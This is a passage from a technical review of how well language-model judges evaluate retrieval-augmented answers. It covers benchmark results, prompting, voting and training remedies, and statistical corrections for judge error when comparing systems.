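| Matching a reference answer (*Judge's Verdict*) | Kappa of 0.73 | 0 | 73% |
| Faithfulness of RAGTruth summaries | 82.6% | 50% | 65% |
| Faithfulness of summaries in ContextualJudgeBench | 50.8% | 25% | 34% |
| Citation support in TREC answers | 56% | 34% | 33% |
| Faithfulness of FaithBench summaries | 65.9% | 50% | 32% |

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is, as the audit of 21 judges also found on chat answers. This is why 56% agreement on citations sounds more impressive than a kappa of 0.33. The favourable results in *Judge's Verdict* are already corrected for chance, so this inflation cannot explain them.

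A supplied reference answer is a more likely cause there. The best direct evidence comes from Guerra and colleagues, whose judges rated far more of the correct answers highly when they could see a reference. But a reference is not essential, since GPT-4o did nearly as well on RAGTruth without one.

The difficulty of the cases has the clearest effect. RAGTruth and FaithBench both test whether a judge can tell if a summary is faithful to an article. GPT-4o used the same prompt for both, but covered only half as much of the distance on FaithBench. Its FaithBench result is close to its result on faithfulness in ContextualJudgeBench, so the two benchmarks give similar results for subtle errors, even though FaithBench uses single summaries and ContextualJudgeBench uses pairs. Since FaithBench selected articles on which earlier detectors had disagreed, the contrast with RAGTruth probably exaggerates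 the difference between everyday and difficult summaries.

Abstention is harder to compare because most of the human studies do not report it separately. Mohammadi found that people and judges could easily tell whether a response had answered a part of the question. In ContextualJudgeBench, however, even o1 often failed to prefer the correct abstention. Mohammadi's task may have been easier because the judges had an explicit category for correctly withheld answers and did not have to choose between an abstention and a fluent answer.

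The TREC answers came from ordinary competing systems, and nobody chose them to be hard to judge. GPT-4o still had low agreement with the human raters, which is a reason not to assume that everyday responses are easy to judge. However, the recheck suggests that the raters caused a good part of the disagreement.

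## Attempts to make judges use context better

Showing a judge human annotations of the same article improves its faithfulness verdicts, but people must write new annotations for every source. Researchers have also tried better prompts, several votes per verdict, and further training, which don't require annotating every source. Most of the evidence comes from ContextualJudgeBench. A judge's average there can rise even when its score on one kind of question falls, so it helps to read its two abstention scores together. If the context has no influence on the verdicts, these two scores cannot add up to more than 100.

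### Naming the criterion

In the standard test, the judge receives the full list of criteria in order of priority and has to work out which one decides between the two responses. Xu and colleagues also tested all 20 models with a prompt that named only the deciding criterion. o1's average rose from 55.3% to 63.1%, and GPT-4o's from 45.8% to 51.2%.

Conciseness accounts for about 95% of o1's gain. On faithfulness, o1's score rose by only 0.8 points in question answering and 2.0 in summarization, so choosing the criterion was not its main difficulty there. The new prompt also told judges that a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. That rule counts directly against padded answers, so naming the criterion may not explain all of the gain in conciseness.

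The effect on abstention was very different. The table shows scores under the standard prompt, then under the prompt that named the criterion. Atla-Selene-8B and STEval-70B are fine-tuned judges.

| Judge | Answerable | Unanswerable | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atla-Selene-8B | 74.4 → 8.4 | 26.4 → 88.4 | 100.8 → 96.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 → 0.0 | 43.2 → 93.6 | 71.2 → 93.6 |
| STEval-70B | 50.0 → 69.2 | 42.0 → 5.6 | 92.0 → 74.8 |
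| GPT-4o | 64.0 → 49.6 | 52.0 → 60.4 | 116.0 → 110.0 |
| o1 | 96.0 → 94.8 | 48.4 → 47.2 | 144.4 → 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 → 89.2 | 52.0 → 58.4 | 144.0 → 147.6 |

Atla-Selene-8B went from mostly choosing answers to choosing abstentions almost regardless of whether the context was sufficient. A developer who tested it only on unanswerable questions would see a 62-point improvement and miss this change.

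The prompt's wording may be partly responsible. It described when a refusal is correct but not when one is wrong, so a weak judge could have read it as an instruction to prefer refusals. This would explain the results for Atla-Selene-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not for STEval-70B, which moved in the opposite direction.

Xu and colleagues conclude that specific prompts can partly correct judges' preference for substantive answers. But across the 20 models, the average score rose by 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and fell by 13.7 on answerable ones. The prompt changed which response judges preferred without making them better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

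Naming the criterion is also hard in practice, because a developer comparing two new responses doesn't know which criterion will decide between them. The developer could instead ask the judge about each criterion in turn and apply the order of priorities in code. The judge would then need to be able to call two responses equally faithful, but these prompts required it to pick a winner.

### Checklists, rubrics and model-written references

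Xu and colleagues also tried a more structured prompt. The judge had to explain whether response A was faithful, answer yes or no, do the same for response B, and then compare the two. This hardly changed the scores, even on the faithfulness pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that, for the fine-tuned judges, the unfamiliar format cancelled out any benefit.

The yes-or-no format may have been too coarse as well. In some summarization pairs, the better summary also contains unsupported claims, but fewer than the other. A judge that applied the definition strictly would answer "no" for both summaries and then, following the prompt, move on to another criterion. Counting the supported claims in each response, as Ragas does, would preserve the difference between them.

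Three general methods for improving judges did better:

- **GEval** has the model write evaluation steps before judging, then takes a majority vote over several verdicts.
- **EvalPlanner** has the model write a rubric for the particular question. Its creators also trained a judge to do this, but had not released it, so Xu and colleagues used only the prompt.
- **RevisEval** has the model revise one of the two responses and use the result as a reference answer.

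| Judge and method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Sum | Faithfulness, summarization | Conciseness, question answering | Average of all eight splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 52.0 | 116.0 | 50.8 | 12.9 | 45.8 |
| with GEval | 78.0 | 58.8 | 136.8 | 52.4 | 20.0 | 50.7 |
| with EvalPlanner | 76.0 | 57.6 | 133.6 | 52.8 | 37.6 | 51.4 |
| with RevisEval | 72.0 | 49.6 | 121.6 | 54.0 | 15.3 | 49.8 |
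| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 22.8 | 94.0 | 42.4 | 11.8 | 38.8 |
| with GEval | 78.8 | 28.8 | 107.6 | 44.0 | 10.6 | 41.1 |
| with EvalPlanner | 84.0 | 20.8 | 104.8 | 43.2 | 10.1 | 37.4 |
| with RevisEval | 90.8 | 12.8 | 103.6 | 52.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 |

GEval and EvalPlanner raised both of GPT-4o's abstention scores, so they improved its discrimination. The three methods' averages are too close to rank, but EvalPlanner uses the fewest resources because it changes only the prompt. More than half of EvalPlanner's gain came from conciseness in question answering. No method raised GPT-4o's faithfulness score for summaries by more than 3.2 points.

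EvalPlanner lowered GPT-4o-mini's average, and Xu and colleagues suggest that smaller models can't write good enough rubrics. RevisEval gave GPT-4o-mini its highest average, including a 10-point gain in judging the faithfulness of summaries, but made it even less likely to prefer a correct abstention. This may be because GPT-4o-mini sometimes revised a correct abstention into an answer, which then became the reference.

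### Juries and repeated votes

Another remedy is to collect several verdicts and take the majority. Xu and colleagues formed one jury from three 8-billion-parameter judges and another from three 70-billion-parameter judges. The juries usually did no better than their strongest members, and they did not do much better on any split.

They attribute this to weak agreement, which they measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it can be used with more than two raters. Alpha barely exceeded 0.2 even on the best split.

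Weak agreement alone need not make a jury useless, because voting works best when judges make different mistakes. Suppose that three judges are each right with probability p, make errors independently and face two equally common verdicts. Then

α ≈ (2p − 1)²

jury accuracy = 3p² − 2p³

An alpha of 0.2 implies that each judge is right about 72% of the time, while the jury would be right about 81% of the time.

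The advantage of a jury disappears when one judge is much better than the others. If three independent judges are right 80%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 74% of the time, so a developer would do better to use the best judge alone. The large jury had this problem, since SFRJudge-70B averaged 51.4% while the other two judges averaged 39.6% and 41.9%.

Voting also cannot correct an error that most of the jury shares. On unanswerable questions, the three small judges scored 12.0%, 22.0% and 26.4%, so a majority probably seldom chose the abstention. The counting rule made it even harder for the jury to succeed, because a judge's vote counted as a tie if its choice changed when the responses swapped places, and the jury failed any pair without a clear winner.

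The team also took ten verdicts from each judge, with some randomness in its output, and used the majority. This method, called self-consistency, had little effect either. Repeated voting makes a judge's usual choice more certain, whether or not that choice is correct. If a judge picks the right response 70% of the time on one pair and 30% of the time on another, a ten-vote majority will be correct about 85% of the time on the first pair and 5% on the second, with ties about 10% of the time on each. Across both pairs, the judge is right no more often than before.

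Xu and colleagues think that voting failed because judges had seen little contextual evaluation in training. That may be part of the reason, but the gains from voting are small on more familiar tasks too. In *J1* (2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues trained two judges to reason before giving a verdict. On Preference Proxy Evaluations, a general benchmark, taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised the smaller judge's accuracy from 59.8% to 61.3% and the larger one's from 69.6% to 70.4%. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), which introduces the FARE family of judges, reports that voting raised accuracy by up to 3.3 points on one part of the same benchmark but lowered it for both FARE models on the coding part.

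### Training judges to reason

Training for extended reasoning helped more than voting did. DeepSeek trained Llama-3.3-70B on long chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model averaged 51.4% on ContextualJudgeBench, compared with 47.0% for the original Llama model.

Abstention accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the two models. The reasoning version scored 89.6% on answerable questions and 50.4% on unanswerable ones, up from 71.6% and 42.4%. The sum of the two scores rose from 114 to 140, which is strong evidence that the model got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Unlike voting, which can only repeat a model's existing tendencies, this training changed them. But the score for faithfulness in summarization stayed at 48.4%, and the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

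Whitehouse and colleagues trained the J1 judges specifically to reason about verdicts, using reinforcement learning on 22,000 artificial response pairs. They rewarded consistency only if the judge chose correctly in both response orders. On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy rose from 48.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 60.0% for the judge trained from it. None of their five benchmarks is dedicated to contextual evaluation, so it is unclear whether this training would help a judge follow a supplied passage.

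The FARE judges learned from 2.5 million examples. For each example, the model produced four verdicts, and the developers trained it on a correct one if there was one. On the hard version of VerifyBench, in which the judge checks an answer against a reference, FARE-20B scored 85.1%, compared with 83.6% for the model it was trained from. FARE-8B improved more, from 72.6% to 78.4%, while GPT-5 scored 90.5%. A judge can often check these answers by solving the problem itself, so the gains do not show that the FARE judges follow the reference when it contradicts their own answer.

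*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* does not include ContextualJudgeBench among its core benchmarks. LongRM and Judge-R1, which are trained to judge long texts, come closer to contextual evaluation.

### How ordinary judge training affects abstention

Most fine-tuned judges learn from comparisons of responses to ordinary requests. Xu and colleagues compared several of these judges with the general-purpose models they were fine-tuned from.

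| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable | Sum | Average of all eight splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 43.2 | 71.2 | 29.7 |
| SFRJudge-8B | 70.8 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 39.3 |
| Atla-Selene-8B | 74.4 | 26.4 | 100.8 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.6 | 48.0 | 107.6 | 43.4 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 120.0 | 51.4 |

Each of the three judges had a higher average score than its starting model but was worse at recognising correct abstentions. SFRJudge-8B's score for recognising them was about half of Llama-3.1-8B's. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few correct abstentions, so the judges may have learned that a good response always tries to do what the user asks.

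The sums rose, so training did not simply destroy an ability that the original models had. Llama-3.1-8B often changed its choice when the order of the responses changed, while the judges trained from it were more consistent but strongly favoured responses that gave an answer. This is still harmful for a team testing a RAG system, because such a judge would often prefer a version that invents answers to one that admits the documents are insufficient.

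### Training on pairs that depend on the passage

If the training data caused this problem, better data should reduce it. Coman and colleagues tested this with RAGferee, a method that turns question-answering data into pairs of responses in which the better response depends on the supplied documents.

They started with MS MARCO, a collection of about 800,000 search queries, each with ten passages. They left out queries already marked as having no answer, because these would be too easy. They then looked for the full web document behind each passage. If they could not find the document for a passage that contributed to the answer, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. The remaining documents are often on topic but lack the key information, so a judge cannot spot these cases just by noticing that the topic is wrong. Because the relabelling is automatic, some of these questions may still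 be answerable from the remaining documents.

Several open-weight models answered a varied sample of the questions. DeepSeek-V3 then labelled whether each response was relevant, whether the documents supported it and whether it abstained. For an answerable question, the better response is relevant and supported, while the worse one is irrelevant, unsupported or both. For an unanswerable question, the better response abstains and the worse one attempts an answer. The training set has 4,000 pairs, about 400 of them for unanswerable questions.

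Coman and colleagues used the pairs to train reward models. The training assumes that

P(better response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ is the score of the better response and s₂ that of the worse one. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the model to make this probability higher.

The four reward models scored 70.0% to 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, where chance for them is 50%, so their scores cannot be compared directly with o1's consistent accuracy of 55.3%, for which chance is 25%. According to the paper's abstract, RAGferee beats reward models with over 70 billion parameters by 15.5 points, but the reward model it beat by that margin has 27 billion parameters and scored 59.7%. The 70-billion-parameter models in the comparison were pairwise judges, for which chance is 25%.

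Coman and colleagues also trained pairwise judges on the same data, which makes a direct comparison possible. The table gives consistent accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 28.0 | 46.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.3 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 42.4 | 50.4 |

The 14-billion-parameter judge scored within sampling error of o1 and slightly higher than SFRJudge-70B, which is five times its size and was trained on 680,000 pairs. This is good evidence that the content of the training pairs matters more than their number. The reward models are further evidence, since 500 pairs were enough for them to beat most general-purpose reward models.

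The RAGferee reward models scored 66% to 83% on unanswerable questions, compared with 8% to 31% for the general-purpose reward models, and did not lose accuracy on answerable questions. But they were worse at recognising the more complete summary, scoring 63% to 67% against 70% to 73%.

On RAG-RewardBench, the RAGferee models improved by 3 to 8 points when Coman and colleagues deleted the documents. The team takes this as a sign that their models use the text they receive. The result shows that the documents influenced the models' judgments, but on this benchmark they made those judgments less accurate.

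### Reward models for legal questions

Franzone and colleagues applied a similar approach to law in September 2026. To build LegalRewardBench, they had four language models answer each question from each version of its context, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the answers. They then compared every pair of answers to the same question and context. For answerable questions, they ranked responses first by whether the model attempted an answer, then by faithfulness, then legal correctness, then completeness. For unanswerable questions, they preferred abstention and used no other criterion. Two-thirds of the 3,600 comparisons were ties, which left 1,220 pairs.

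They trained their models with direct preference optimization (DPO). The model sees a prompt with a better and a worse response, and training raises the probability it assigns to the better one relative to the worse one. The loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −log σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here Δ₁ is how much the log-probability of the better response has changed since training began, Δ₂ is the same for the worse response, and β controls how strongly the model responds to each pair. Franzone and colleagues used β = 0.1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of the better response has risen by 5 and that of the worse one has fallen by 15, the loss is 0.13.

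Ordinary fine-tuning on only the better responses helped much less than DPO. It raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on the ContextualJudgeBench test pairs from 56.8% to 60.3%, whereas DPO on the same data raised it to 72.7%. Fine-tuning taught the model to write good responses but not to reject bad ones. The test also favours DPO, because it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two responses, and DPO trains the model to separate those probabilities.

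The next table shows Ministral-8B's accuracy on 280 legal pairs after different kinds of training. Guessing again gives 50%.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3 |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6 |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9 |
| ContextualJudgeBench and original legal pairs | 66.0 |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8 |
| ContextualJudgeBench and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9 |

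General data about using context helped more than the original legal data. The largest gain came from rewriting the legal pairs so that the two responses in each had similar lengths. Franzone and colleagues conclude that differences in length had kept the models from learning to judge grounding.

### Was it the length?

The rise to 84.9% is weaker evidence for the conclusion about length than it appears, because the team rewrote the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs. Only the models trained on rewritten pairs were therefore tested on the kind of data they had trained on.

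Besides changing length, the rewriting made abstentions nearly always the better response in the rewritten pairs. In many answerable pairs, the worse response was a short abstention, which the team replaced with a confident answer that Ministral-8B wrote without using the context. In unanswerable pairs, the team replaced the short, correct abstentions with longer ones, also written by Ministral-8B. These two kinds of pair make up 86% of the test. A model could therefore do well without reading the legal passage, by preferring abstentions to answers and, when both responses are answers, preferring the one Ministral didn't write. Franzone and colleagues do not report scores with the passages removed, which would reveal such a shortcut.

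Results on ContextualJudgeBench, whose pairs the team did not rewrite, do not support the conclusion about length. Ministral-8B scored 73.7% on the benchmark after training on the benchmark's data and the original legal pairs. When length-balanced pairs replaced the original pairs, it averaged 72.0% over three training runs.

That benchmark does provide evidence of better discrimination. Ministral-8B's score rose from 74.4% to 93.0% on answerable questions and from 30.0% to 78.0% on unanswerable ones, so the sum rose from 104 to 171. But the model had trained on other pairs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned to tell the dataset's answers from the generated ones by their style. The RAGferee models had similar sums without training on any of the benchmark's pairs, so they are stronger evidence that this kind of training works.

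Length continued to affect the scores after training. On ContextualJudgeBench, Ministral-8B recognised the more concise answer in 96% of question-answering pairs but the more complete one in only 50%. The team reviewed 40 of its errors and found that in 55% of them it had failed to prefer the more complete response. They attribute this to the training data, where only 38 of the 1,220 legal pairs were decided by completeness.

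Scoring responses separately does not prevent a bias toward longer answers. In tests by Nandakishore, reversing the order of the responses changed a reward model's choice on 0.2% of items, compared with 22% for a pairwise judge. But when the correct answer was not the longer one, the reward model's accuracy fell from 48% to 8%, while the pairwise judge's fell from 56% to 34%.

### Can a model's labels be trusted?

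Both projects used a language model to label their training data, so the trained judges could have learned its mistakes. This risk is lower for 957 of the 1,220 legal pairs, where the labelling model only had to identify whether a response had answered or abstained, and the design of the context determined which was right. Four models agreed on that question 99.9% of the time. Most of the other 263 pairs depend on faithfulness, where agreement was much weaker.

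Coman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human ones. ContextualJudgeBench allows an indirect check because people rated the responses in its three summarization splits. On those splits, the best RAGferee reward model scored 5.8 points higher on average than the best general-purpose one. Its lead was 21.3 points on the five question-answering splits, where language models wrote many of the responses. The lead may be smaller on the human-rated pairs because training partly taught the model to recognise machine-made errors, or because RAGferee's training data contains questions and no summaries.

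### Transfer to United States law

Franzone and colleagues also tested the trained models on American law, although the legal training data came from the Australian state of Victoria. One test has 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, each with the relevant statute. The other has 117 multiple-choice questions from the bar exam, each with a passage of case law. The table shows accuracy before and after training. Guessing would give 50%.

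| Model | Housing law | Bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2 → 70.4 | 56.4 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8 → 55.4 | 54.7 → 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8 → 53.0 | 60.7 → 61.5 |

Only Ministral-8B's gain on housing law is clearly larger than sampling error. Before training, the model answered "Yes" to almost every question, so it was right on all the questions where "Yes" was correct and on 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the others. These figures add up to 135 instead of 100, so the model got better at telling the two kinds of question apart, unlike Atla-Selene-8B, whose answers reversed under the new prompt. But it also started getting about two in five of the "Yes" questions wrong.

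The two Qwen models barely improved on either test, even though one of them is more than three times the size of Ministral-8B. Franzone and colleagues suggest that the habit of checking a text transfers more easily than legal reasoning, which the bar exam requires more of. That could explain why Ministral-8B's results differed between the two tests, but not why the Qwen models gained so little on housing law, where the prompt included the statute.

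## How judge errors distort a comparison of two systems

Even a judge trained on pairs that depend on the passage still makes mistakes. Whether they matter to a developer choosing between two systems depends on three numbers for each system. Let p be the share of its responses that are really faithful, s the probability that the judge accepts a faithful response, and t the probability that it rejects an unfaithful one. The judge approves a share ps of responses correctly and a share (1 − p)(1 − t) by mistake, so the observed rate is

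q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

Suppose system A is faithful 90% of the time and system B 80%, with s = 0.95 and t = 0.60 for both. A then scores 0.855 + 0.04 = 0.895 and B scores 0.76 + 0.08 = 0.84, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 5.5. Rearranging the formula shows why:

q = p(s + t − 1) + (1 − t)

q(A) − q(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (s + t − 1)

If s and t are the same for both systems and add up to more than 1, the judge ranks the systems correctly, apart from sampling error. But the measured gap is smaller than the true one, so the developer needs about three times as many responses to detect it as with a perfect judge.

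### Judges that accept too readily

The gap shrinks further when t is low. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. People had labelled the feedback from six of the feedback-writing models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With s = 0.96 and t = 0.25, a true 10-point gap would appear as 2.1 points. Such a judge would still be right about 91% of the time, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

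Majority voting did little to catch invalid feedback, so the team tried a veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object. The veto's largest error in estimating the share of a system's feedback that was valid was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The veto still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

A second method uses human labels for some of the systems to estimate every system's true rate and every judge's s and t together. With five labelled systems, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The paper calls this a twofold improvement on the veto, but that compares the new method's average error over six held-out systems with the largest of the veto's six errors, 2.8 points, which favours the new method. The method also assumes that a judge's s and t hardly vary between systems, and there are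 good reasons to doubt that in contextual evaluation.

### How the ranking reverses

Now let the judge miss most of B's errors, so that t = 0.20 for B.

| System | True rate | s | t | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.895 |
| B, equal errors | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.840 |
| B, errors mostly missed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.920 |

B now leads by 2.5 points in the judge's scores, although it is actually 10 points worse. The ranking reverses whenever the judge catches fewer than 32.5% of B's unfaithful responses. Collecting more verdicts makes the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it. With 10,000 responses per system, B would still lead by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 0.8 points.

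Repeating the comparison with another judge is a weak safeguard. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses that users had already voted on. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of the nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that winner for 22 of them, but both were wrong about the same pair, so checking one judge against the other would not have revealed the error. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably reach the human verdict on 16 of the 23 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

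These were ordinary chat responses with one user's vote each, so a judge that disagrees with the vote is not always wrong. But the result is consistent with the pilot in which Claude Haiku 4.5's lead over Llama disappeared under a different judge.

### Why context makes unequal errors likely

A judge can have different error rates for two systems without treating either one unfairly. Unfaithful responses come in several kinds, and some are harder to catch. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each kind among a system's unfaithful responses, then

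t = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …

Suppose the judge accepts every true claim that it learned in training, even when the passage doesn't support it, but rejects 60% of other unfaithful claims. If two-thirds of B's unfaithful responses are true claims that the judge learned in training, t for B is ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.20, the value that reversed the ranking. B might have more of these responses simply because it answers from memory more often.

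Conflicts with the judge's knowledge also affect s. Suppose A retrieves newer documents, so 10% of its faithful responses contradict what the judge learned in training, and the judge accepts only half of those. Then s for A falls from 0.95 to 0.905, and A's measured lead over B shrinks from the 5.5 points of the equal-error case to about 1.5.

Length can have a similar effect, since an unsupported clause is easier to miss in a long answer than in a one-line reply. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a method for testing RAG judges, treats comparisons of different answers as descriptive only, because the answers differ in style, refusal rate and difficulty.

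*The RAT* (von Däniken et al., 2026) reports differences in abstention. Three models answered HotpotQA questions, which require information from two documents, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and an abstention always counted as a failure. The table gives percentages for hybrid retrieval, which combines word matching with a search by meaning.

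| Model | Abstained | Correct | s | t | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 3.2 | 30.4 | 88 | 57 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.8 | 31.5 | 93 | 62 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37.5 | 32.9 | 94 | 68 | 52 |

The judge's ranking is the exact reverse of the true one. (The paper's calibration table gives the true rate as 21% for all three models, but that appears to be the retrieval success rate. The rates above come from its main results, and putting them into the formula for q reproduces the judged rates.)

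Abstention could account for most of the difference in t. A judge that accepted 23% of abstentions and 44% of wrong answers, whichever model wrote them, would have t values of 57%, 63% and 68%, almost the same as those in the table. This doesn't prove that abstention is the cause. Exact matching also probably marks some correct answers as wrong because of their wording. A model that rarely abstains would have more such answers, so the judge's ranking may be less wrong than it looks.

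The choice of criterion matters even more here. Von Däniken and colleagues also counted how often each model answered correctly when retrieval had succeeded and abstained when it had failed. Qwen met this criterion on 50.3% of questions and Apertus on 13.8%.

### When one kind of answer is harder to check

The type of evidence behind an answer can also change the judge's error rates. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested six systems on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records, so the answer key did not depend on human raters. One system could query a database of these records, four searched research articles, and one answered from memory.

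When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the questions and answers, it accepted 46.6% of the database system's wrong answers but 6% to 11% of those from the article-search systems. It estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, but the true figure was 52.6%. That system was still the best, so it kept first place, but the same leniency could have ranked a slightly worse system above a better one.

Qwen3-14B did much worse as a judge. Without references or retrieved material, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers from the system that used only memory, and ranked that system first even though the system's true accuracy was 4.2%.

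Giving Claude the retrieved passages and database queries produced a misleadingly good total. It put the database system's accuracy at 52.2%, almost exactly right, while rejecting 24.2% of the correct answers and accepting 26.0% of the wrong ones. The errors cancelled out:

0.526 × 0.758 + 0.474 × 0.260 ≈ 0.522

An accurate average score is weak evidence that a judge grades individual answers accurately, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections may not cancel out for the next system. When given the reference answers, Claude agreed with the key on 99.4% of all answers and ranked the six systems correctly. The passages helped little because many questions asked for a median or count over hundreds of devices, which can't be determined from eight passages.

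### Correcting the observed rate

If s and t are known, solving the formula for p removes the distortion:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For A, this gives (0.895 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.90. For B with t = 0.20, it gives (0.92 − 0.80) / 0.15 = 0.80, which restores the true ranking.

The correction fails when s + t = 1, because the judge then accepts faithful and unfaithful responses equally often and its verdicts carry no information about p. When s + t is just above 1, the small denominator magnifies errors in q, s and t. When s + t is below 1, the judge accepts unfaithful responses more often than faithful ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-random judging as an assumption of the method.

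Using one system's error rates to correct both can enlarge a false lead. If the developer measures t = 0.60 on A and applies it to B, B's corrected rate is (0.92 − 0.40) / 0.55 ≈ 0.945, and its false lead grows from 2.5 points to 4.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, judging their reasoning with the final answers removed, scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Mistral accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on Qwen put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points, which excluded Gemma's actual lead. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included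 that lead but was too wide to show which model was better, running from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

The questions came with no passage, so the case shows the effect unequal errors can have but not how common they are in RAG. Fiedler recommends reporting s, t and their sum for each system, along with the difference between the two sums. But on mathematics questions, where that difference was not statistically significant, the shared correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3.

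### What a small human-labelled sample can do

In practice, s and t have to come from responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

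Here n is the number of responses with only the judge's verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled responses that are unfaithful and faithful. The rarer kind usually limits precision. A random sample of 200 responses from A would contain about 20 unfaithful ones, giving t a margin of error of 21 points.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels without estimating s and t. It starts with the average human label and adjusts it by comparing the judge's scores on the two sets of responses:

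p = human average on labelled responses + λ × (judge average on the rest − judge average on labelled responses)

The original method sets λ = 1. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. The next table shows the results of applying these methods to system A, with 200 human labels and 2,000 further verdicts from the judge.

| Method | 95% margin of error (points) |
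|---|---|
| Correction using s and t | ±7.0 |
| PPI | ±4.3 |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 |

For this judge, the classical correction is worse than using the human labels alone. If s and t were equal, both would have to be above about 93% for the correction to beat the labels at a true rate of 90%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons and found none good enough for the correction to beat human labels, although one judge was good enough on an easier benchmark. They also say that about 200 labels can give an interval narrower than 10 points. Their example has an observed rate of 30% and t = 0.70, which implies a true rate of zero, so it is a poor guide for a system that is usually right.

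PPI++ does better, but most of its precision comes from the human labels. With 200 human labels for each system, it would estimate A's lead as 10 points with a margin of error of about 6.5 points, compared with 6.9 from the labels alone. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, such corrections can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

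Results on real data are similar. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three other models, with people labelling 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. In some cases, 90% intervals from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the classical correction. But the true win rates were between 45% and 52%, so even the PPI++ intervals were too wide to show which model was better.

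Correction can also make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare responses from six chatbots, and its raw verdicts ranked the chatbots correctly in 86% of trials. Correcting the verdicts with labels for 10% of the data reduced that rate to 46%, while in the trials with labels for 40%, correction raised the rate from 61% to 75%. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never gave the correct ranking, but correction with labels for 10% of the data raised its rate to 37%.

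*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to measures of retrieval quality in cases where people label individual documents but the score applies to a whole query.

### Which responses people should label

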